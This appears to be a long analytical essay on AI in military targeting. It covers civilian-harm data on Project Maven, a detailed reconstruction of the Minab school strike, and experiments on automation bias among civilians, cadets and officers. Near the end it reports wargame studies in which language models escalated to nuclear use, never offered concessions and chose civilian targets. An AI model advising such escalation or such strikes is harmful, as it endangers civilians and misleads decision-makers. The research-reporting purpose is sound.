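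The death counts also have weaknesses. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars builds its Somalia records from US military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents obtained by journalists. Several countries' forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for inclusion may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Narrow criteria may miss US strikes, because the United States has in the past passed off covert strikes as someone else's.

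Estimates of civilian deaths depend heavily on which incidents are counted. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that the US military has confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. The US military's figure is 5. The two minimums in the Maven analysis total 104 deaths over four years, more than the minimum of 91 since 2007, so the analysis probably also includes weaker reports. If Airwars treated both periods alike, including those reports affects the comparison between the periods less than it affects the totals.

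Shabibi's main conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this, which is a useful answer to Palantir's claim to Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians". But the data don't show that Maven increased the harm either, because civilian deaths might have risen just as much, or more, without it.

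### Two strikes with a reported link to AI

Individual cases, unlike the totals, can show how a detection led to a death. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. He lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

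If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander then had one more object to judge in the middle of a raid, with no information about who was inside. Better detection protects civilians only if the people using it have the time and means to identify what it finds.

Airwars (2026) worked with The Independent to investigate another death, that of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when the reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, even the military could not compare strikes made with and without AI, and so could not support its claims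 about the benefits of AI.

### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) gives US Central Command's total as 5,500 by 11 March, and the total reached 13,000 after 38 days. The pace therefore fell from about 1,000 on the first day to about 400 a day over the next week and a half, and then to fewer than 300 a day. The United States had mostly exhausted its target list by July, according to a Newsweek article of 26 November that cites Axios.

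A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That figure measures how fast the attacks took place, not how long someone had to consider each target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the United States had compiled its list of Iranian targets over decades, and that military lawyers reviewed it. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. Planners added hundreds more in the last few weeks before the war.

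Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If 50 people each spent 24 working hours reviewing 1,000 targets, each target would get 72 minutes of review, compared with about 7 minutes if only 5 people did the work. The strike rate would be one every 86 seconds in both cases.

Early preparation creates a different danger, because a place may change between the last careful check and the strike. A large opening attack makes this worse, since staff have to recheck many old records at once. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Washington Post that older targets might not have received updated vetting because of the operation's speed and scale. Later in a war, as the prepared list runs out, a growing share of targets are new, and staff must identify, check and approve them during the fighting.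 The time available for each target is therefore a more serious concern in July than on the first day.

### Strike counts and progress

A total of 13,000 targets struck measures how much the American military did, but is a poor measure of what it achieved. The total never falls, because a factory still counts as a target struck after Iran rebuilds it. Six weeks into a ceasefire, CNN reported intelligence that Iran was restoring its forces faster than American agencies had expected, and that it could fully rebuild its drone programme in as little as six months. *Intel community debunks Trump commander's sworn testimony on Iran*, from the strongly partisan site AlterNet, contrasts this intelligence with the testimony of Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. Software that produces targets faster will raise the total whether or not the targets are worth hitting.

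There is less support for the further argument that counting strikes misled American leaders about the war. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* attributes some of Trump's optimism to the capture of Maduro, which came before the first strike. It also reports that the CIA warned weeks before the war that hardliners might replace Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that Ratcliffe had described options for regime change as "farcical". Leaders therefore had better information than a strike count, at least about the political outcome.

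The White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also shown how they might receive unwelcome assessments. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US military, judged that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to Trump's claim. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July 2026) that the White House and Hegseth were furious. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Strike totals may have made an optimistic view easier to defend, but this episode suggests that the optimism had other sources.

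### A school in the target database

On the morning of 28 February, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran, because of a mistake that had been in American records for years. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. Satellite images that the Washington Post examined show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. The school's existence was public, and Reuters found it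 by searching Iranian business listings.

American records still classified the building as a naval facility, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In March, one person familiar with the strike had told the Washington Post that officials had identified the building as a factory, and another had mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The naval classification fits the site's history best, but the other descriptions suggest that even people close to the operation were unsure what the target was meant to be.

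The official record is kept in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA oversees. MIDB dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. Each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's entry. The person thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts.

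In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, so the note did not appear in the official entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that too few people in the staffs and agencies involved learned of it. As with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, someone in the American government knew what the building was, but the database that targeteers used was wrong.

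The Pentagon has been planning for years to replace MIDB with MARS, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, which is supposed to automate much of the work that people now do by hand. MARS is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and its report on MARS lists technical and operational risks that the DIA and others had identified. A working MARS might have brought the 2019 note to a targeteer's attention, but only if it had been connected to the analyst's tool. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official one.

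### Reviews, vetting and warnings

Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Democratic Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" despite the analyst's concerns.

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. That would date it to about 2019, well after the wall went up and about two years after the play area appeared, so it should already have shown both. The age of the imagery therefore can't be the whole explanation. A reviewer also had to notice these features and ask what they meant. Someone who has just read "naval facility" in the official entry may see a new wall as an ordinary change inside a military compound. Albergotti's sources similarly said that reviewers who didn't compare newer images with older ones had little reason to doubt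 the entry.

The Los Angeles Times could not determine whether any outside agency vetted the school before the war. Central Command reviewed its Iranian targets, but vetting by outside agencies is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But Just Security writes that Central Command officers reportedly created the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data without checking it against current imagery or intelligence.

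In July, CNN cited three anonymous sources who said senior officers had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for target development, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said the officers bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The Pentagon had published no findings to check these claims against.

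If they are right, the lost note was only part of the failure, because the commanders knew they were relying on old records, though they may never have heard of the school. In their defence, a warning that applies to a large part of a list doesn't show which entry is a school, and rechecking everything takes time. But buildings, unlike missile launchers, can't move, so commanders could have struck the recently checked targets first and left the fixed sites with older records until someone had rechecked them.

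### The strike and the death toll

After bombs started falling on Tehran, teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children. Just Security describes three hits on the school compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second then hit. But Abdollah Karyanipak, a father who was waiting at the door, told the Washington Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds, which would have left no time to move anyone. A local media organisation with ties to the government was present at his interview, though he had no obvious reason to shorten the interval.

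The interval matters because someone might have seen the first impact and stopped later attacks if the gap was several minutes, but not if it was seconds. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that ships fire from a long distance, so no pilot was above the school to notice children in the yard.

Estimates of the death toll vary. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead, Turse (2026) reported at least 175 in *Pentagon Report*, and KSL reported 182 in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Most of the variation traces back to a few original counts.

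| Origin of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, by the end of the day | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 |
| UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 |
| Iranian state media, according to the Washington Post | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 |

The number 168 appears in the table both as a total and as the number of children. The Associated Press says Iranian state media reported it as the death toll, and Iran's football team wore it on their jackets. If some reports mistook this total for a count of children and added 14 adults, that would explain the figure of 182.

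Airwars has the most reliable count because it worked from individual names. It searched open sources for months and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. Its upper figure of 168 allows for people it could not identify.

### The damage assessment and the inquiry

Within a week, analysts had completed the first two phases of the battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Such assessments seldom reveal that a target was the wrong one, but here the analysts could also check Iranian reports of a school. The US official who spoke to the Associated Press said the military knew at once that it had carried out strikes in the area but needed time to verify those reports.

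In the third phase, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this phase as of early July, and called that unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. One said that the Pentagon was "in damage control" and that its leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the dispute over the nuclear sites.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third phase and that the two could not run at the same time. The first source said that they could have. An independent inquiry is a reasonable way to find out who was at fault, particularly since the DIA may have been partly to blame for the bad data, but it is a poor substitute for the third phase if other staff can't use its findings. CNN's sources said that Central Command allowed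 only a handful of officers to see the interviews with those involved in the strike, even though commanders were still attacking Iran in July and might have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

The general submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command then kept it for further examination. The US official told CNN that it did so because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In June Hegseth said that the Pentagon would release the report "when the appropriate time is right", but it had still not done so in September. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Minab is a more complicated case, but two dozen Democratic senators argued in July that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account.

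### What the president said

Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. On 9 March he suggested that Iran might have used a Tomahawk, which he described as "very generic" and sold to other countries. Only a few American allies have Tomahawks, and Iran does not. RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* attributes his accusation to unconfirmed early intelligence. One person it quotes said that when a president asks a question, "the best thing to say is you don't know", because correcting the record later is so hard.

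This is the only episode in the public record of Minab in which specific intelligence about the school reportedly reached the president, and that intelligence was wrong, though it was quickly corrected. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's investigation had found the United States responsible. Trump, who had said he was not certain who was to blame, said he would accept the Pentagon's conclusions, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But in late June, about two months after the general submitted the report, Trump said, "I don't think it was us." He said he had not read the report and had seen nothing to suggest that the United States had carried out the attack.

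In July the president told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible". He also suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated", and doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. This pattern would fit the anchoring on a first report that Hughes and colleagues describe, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that he had a political reason not to accept blame. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

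### People, stale data or software

Albergotti blamed people in an article published less than three weeks after the strike. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. In their view, AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on the list for years. A former senior defence official similarly warned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven was involved.

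The Washington Post also reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them during the planning. This is consistent with the account of an old list, because a platform that draws on the official database can suggest sites listed there under whatever description the database gives. No public evidence shows whether Maven suggested the school, but if it did, it most likely repeated a mistake that people had made years earlier.

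In September Bloomberg published a longer account, citing Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the inquiry, that attributed a larger role to the software. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Ukrainian news report in Russian, summarises it. Bloomberg's sources described a combination of mistaken intelligence, outdated images and too much trust in Maven. Some of Central Command's staff had expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike.

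Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true, because the software may have worked as intended while the staff relied on it for a check it didn't perform. This is close to automation bias, except that the staff treated the absence of a warning as advice. People are more likely to make this mistake with a platform that combines more than 150 sources, because it looks as though someone has already compared them.

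Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, in which warnings did appear and senior officers bypassed them. The warnings may have been in a different system from Maven, or may have reached commanders but not the staff who prepared the targets. Officials may also have given reporters different explanations to protect their own careers, since blaming trust in software reflects less badly on commanders than saying they ignored an alert. Only the inquiry's report, with the system's records attached, could show who saw which warning.

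Bloomberg also pointed to staff cuts. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to limit civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on that team checked the Minab site before the strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

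The entry was already wrong in 2019, so the cuts can't explain how the mistake began. Bryant said it was well known when he worked there that the no-strike list was out of date. The cuts may still explain why nobody caught the mistake in time. Ten people could not have rechecked thousands of targets in the last weeks before a war, but they could have focused on buildings close to homes, clinics and schools.

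Lawfare accepts that bad data probably caused the strike, but argues that AI makes such errors more dangerous by letting each operator strike more targets. If a fixed share of records is wrong, a command that strikes twice as many targets without improving its checks will make about twice as many mistakes. Outsiders can't work out that share for Iran from one known school among 13,000 targets, because they have not been able to examine most of the other sites.

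The same technology could also have helped to prevent the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 entries are really schools, and that the software flags 9 of them and also, wrongly, 3 per cent of the rest. Analysts would receive about 159 alerts, of which only 9 would be right. So many false alarms would be a serious problem in a system that warns of attack, but here an analyst could check each alert in perhaps half an hour, and all of them in about 80 hours, or two weeks' work.

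Someone would still have to act on the alerts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven's early work, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

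## Experiments on machine advice about force

Some of Central Command's staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Strike records can't show how common such mistakes are, because counting them requires knowing which advice was wrong, and in a war people find that out late or never. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer in advance, and so can measure both automation bias and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Algorithm aversion can kill people too, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counts the shooting down of the Iranian airliner by the *Vincennes* as a case of it.

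Other experiments test the advice itself, without human participants. Researchers put a language model in charge of an imaginary country or army and record its choices.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Russia. Participants compared the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first had five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see some features only partly or not at all.

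In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave an answer, received a suggestion, and could then change their answer. These conditions differed in whether the suggestion came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no suggestion and could not change their answer.

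Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them more often than a well-tested algorithm did, but when the advisers were still in testing, the algorithm was more persuasive. People may think a partly trained program is safer than a partly trained person.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much participants already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people at each level would change an answer on an algorithm's advice. The rate was 20 per cent at the bottom, rose to 25 per cent in the lower middle, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The explanation is plausible, but few participants were near the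 top of the index, and only 25 answered both of its knowledge questions correctly.

A changed answer may also have been an improvement, since the measure counts people who took good advice along with those who took bad advice. Most participants had little reason to trust their own judgment. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and chance would have given 2.5. A trained image analyst who defers to a machine sets aside much more skill than these participants did.

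### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think military personnel would do this task differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who earned a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
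|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, according to the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong advice from the algorithm, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed the algorithm's advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice from the algorithm, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

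The paper reports two different sets of switching rates without explaining the discrepancy, but in both, the cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as the civilians. The last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

The fifth row is the best measure of automation bias, and the difference there is probably not due to chance. It may understate the cadets' advantage. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. If the practice scores are a fair guide, about 77 per cent of the cadets' first answers were right, compared with 52 per cent of the civilians'. That would mean that, among people who started with the right answer, roughly 11 per cent of cadets and 35 per cent of civilians switched to the wrong one.

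The figures for rejecting right advice are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias and that cadets were no better than civilians at avoiding it. But they define following advice as changing an answer to match it, and their table seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant from the start. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, so there would be about 524 cadet trials with an algorithm if rounds with agreement were included. The table covers 516. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would therefore count as averse. Since about half of all the advice was right, a rate near 45 per cent is roughly what one would expect if most people simply had no reason to change their answers. Kahn and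 colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an algorithm (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent) made almost no difference. The civilians responded almost equally to all of these advisers. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' results as a sign that their trust was well calibrated. Testing is a better reason for trust than whether the adviser is human. In this experiment, though, the researchers made the well-tested adviser wrong as often as the one still in testing, so the cadets were relying on a label that carried no information about accuracy. Similarly, when an officer reads that a targeting model has passed extensive tests,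 those tests may have been run on an earlier version or in a different climate.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but concede that they cannot prove it. The cadets were all American and mostly men, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when far more people had used a chatbot. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. But background in AI had no detectable effect of its own in that analysis, which fits poorly with the idea that learning about AI protected them. General military training or greater effort might explain the result just as well.

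### Rare errors and missing warnings

The algorithm in these experiments was wrong about half the time. Nobody would keep using a system that inaccurate, and people probably check a more accurate one less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent may therefore underestimate the rate for a system that is right 49 times out of 50.

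Researchers make the adviser's errors common so that an experiment needs fewer suggestions. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 8 per cent from one of 18 per cent takes about 180 pieces of wrong advice in each group. If the adviser errs once in 50 suggestions, each group needs 9,000 suggestions, far more than volunteers will sit through. A military that logs its analysts' decisions could collect that many in ordinary work, if someone later established which suggestions had been wrong.

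The aircraft task also leaves out what psychologists call errors of omission, a kind of automation bias in which people fail to act because no advice came. Participants could only make errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. If Bloomberg's account of Minab is right, the staff who relied on Maven to catch old intelligence made an error of omission. Training people to challenge what is on the screen might do little to prevent such errors, because they happen when people don't notice that something is missing.

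A seven-second decision is also not much like an assessment. An analyst who doubts a label can look for older images, call a colleague or wait for the next satellite pass. The chance to check could make automation bias rarer in an office than in the experiment, but the bias could also be more common if analysts assume that someone else has already checked.

### Approving a strike

Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel came closer to real targeting. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tested how a detailed replica of a targeting decision-support system affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

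Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing. He also warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

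His criticism is fair, since much writing on military AI does treat it as settled that people rubber-stamp machine advice. But comparing approval rates for human and machine advice can't rule out automation bias. Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 strikes recommended by humans and 70 of 100 recommended by a machine, and only 50 in each set are justified. The lower approval rate for the machine shows algorithm aversion, yet at least 20 of the machine's strikes that the officers approved were unjustified. Testing for automation bias requires knowing how many bad recommendations people catch, and the published summaries don't include that figure.

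The finding about detailed information has a similar limit. More detail made officers as willing to act on the machine's advice as on a human's, which is an improvement if the advice is good. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a wrong recommendation can also come with details. The Minab school had an entry in the official database, a category and a location, and displaying these on a screen would have made the case for the strike look stronger.

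These results seem to conflict with the Israeli officers' account of spending 20 seconds on each name Lavender marked, but nobody in the experiment had a long list to get through or a commander asking for more targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the early accounts of seconds-long decisions were probably wrong. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, automation bias in individual officers was not the main problem. A command that accepts an error rate of 10 per cent will get about that rate even from officers who follow its rules perfectly, and experiments on individual judgement would find no fault in those officers.

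In some experiments, machine advice has had no detectable effect. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre found that adding AI-generated information made people's decisions neither detectably better nor worse. The participants seemed confident enough in what they could see and hear for themselves. The researchers warn against assuming that the same would happen on a real battlefield. Extending the result to a headquarters would be even riskier, because a general reviewing a list of 200 targets has not seen them first-hand.

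### What senior officers say they trust

Students at America's war colleges are much closer to making strategic decisions than cadets, who will not do so for decades. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of something at once and use people's ratings to work out how much each feature matters. The officers read about an Army technology that used AI in a large war against a comparable enemy. Lushenko varied nine features, including its purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. The officers rated how much they trusted each version, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

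| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Control shared between people and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers cared most about civilian deaths, followed by how many soldiers the technology saved and how much it contributed to the mission. They did not care whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it. One wrote, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight." Lushenko concludes that officers don't defer to machines uncritically, contrary to what some scholars have claimed.

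Lushenko's data show that senior officers have sensible views about AI in general, but not what they would do with a particular piece of advice. The officers read descriptions that stated how precise the technology was and how many people it had killed. A commander deciding whether to rely on new software would badly want that information but usually can't get it. The technologies described also resemble weapons and battlefield equipment more than a system that advises a war cabinet. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply at every level of war, and he makes the worthwhile suggestion that researchers who disagree should repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

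The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. This preference is natural but could be dangerous, because commanders use the intelligence to choose targets. An officer who would never let a machine fire a missile might accept its description of a building with much less thought, even though that description could lead to a strike on the building.

### Three reviewers and one machine

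Militaries usually respond to worries about individual mistakes by adding reviewers. Suppose that three people check a list of targets and that each misses 20 per cent of the errors. If they check independently, the probability that all three miss an error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, so on average they miss 8 of every 1,000 wrong entries.

Now suppose all three reviewers rely on the same machine output and miss an error whenever the output makes it look right. They all miss the same 200 entries, and the survival rate is 20 per cent. The folder has three signatures in both cases, but in the second case the later reviewers have added nothing.

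Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, but even partial dependence lets many more errors through. Suppose the machine's output makes 100 of the 1,000 wrong entries so convincing that every reviewer misses them. Each reviewer also independently misses 100 of the other 900, and so still misses 20 per cent overall. About 101 errors now get past all three reviewers. A fourth reviewer would catch only about one more, because nearly all the remaining errors are entries that the machine has made convincing to everybody.

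Changing what one reviewer sees helps much more. If two of the three depend completely on the output and the third works from the original images without it, 40 errors survive instead of 200. The third reviewer misses as many errors as each of the others, but different ones.

All of this can happen without machines, as the three CIA meetings about the Belgrade coordinates showed. But a shared platform makes the dependence easier to create, since its purpose is to give everyone the same picture. It also makes the dependence harder to notice, because reviewers in different offices or agencies look independent on an organisation chart.

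### Nuclear crises between language models

Research on what language models would recommend is more recent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the findings are now mainly a reason to keep testing new ones.

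Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. One state had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

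On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale that the models did not see. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

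| Level reached at least once in a game | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or other signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row is less alarming than it looks. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent is one game and 14 per cent is two. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, which pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once, by the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. The second row is more troubling because the numbers are larger and the models usually acted deliberately.

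Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game itself may partly explain it. Every game ended with a winner, usually by knockout, and a player that wants to win has little reason to make concessions, whereas a real government can give up an island and survive. But the models avoided even small concessions when they were losing, and an adviser who never mentions small concessions would be a poor one in any crisis.

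### Deadlines and forecasts

Results differed sharply between games with and without a deadline. Nine of Payne's games were open-ended and twelve had a time limit. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost every open-ended game but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline, while Claude won every open-ended game but only 33 per cent of those with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, crises usually have time limits, and a model that looks cautious in tests without one may not stay cautious in a crisis.

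The models' forecasts are especially relevant to intelligence work. In open-ended games, the models predicted their opponents fairly well. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on Payne's scale, which runs to 1,000 at all-out war. In games with deadlines, some predictions were badly wrong. In one, Gemini's assessment included the possibility that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but Gemini forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 launched a strategic strike that turn. In another, Claude interpreted an unfulfilled threat from GPT-5.2 as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", shortly before GPT-5.2 escalated and won.

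American analysts made a comparable mistake in the early 1980s, when they saw the signs of Soviet fear and explained them away. A president who read Gemini's full assessment would at least have found the warning, but a summary is more likely to keep the forecast, which doesn't include it.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide here. A forecaster who predicts that an opponent will keep behaving as before will be right on most turns but will miss the attack. Anyone choosing a model for this work should check its record on surprises separately, though there will be few of them.

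The wording of the models' reasoning is another difficulty. Before one of the accidental all-out wars, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "controlled but decisive", with strikes "strictly limited to military targets". A tired official skimming a page of options might notice the calm, professional tone before noticing that the plan involved using several nuclear weapons.

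### Choosing targets in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested which targets models chose, rather than whether they escalated. He ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. He counted how often the models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and objects with both civilian and military uses. He also assigned the strikes a simulated value for civilian casualties.

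All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini selected 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that could not have been detected by testing each model on a single decision.

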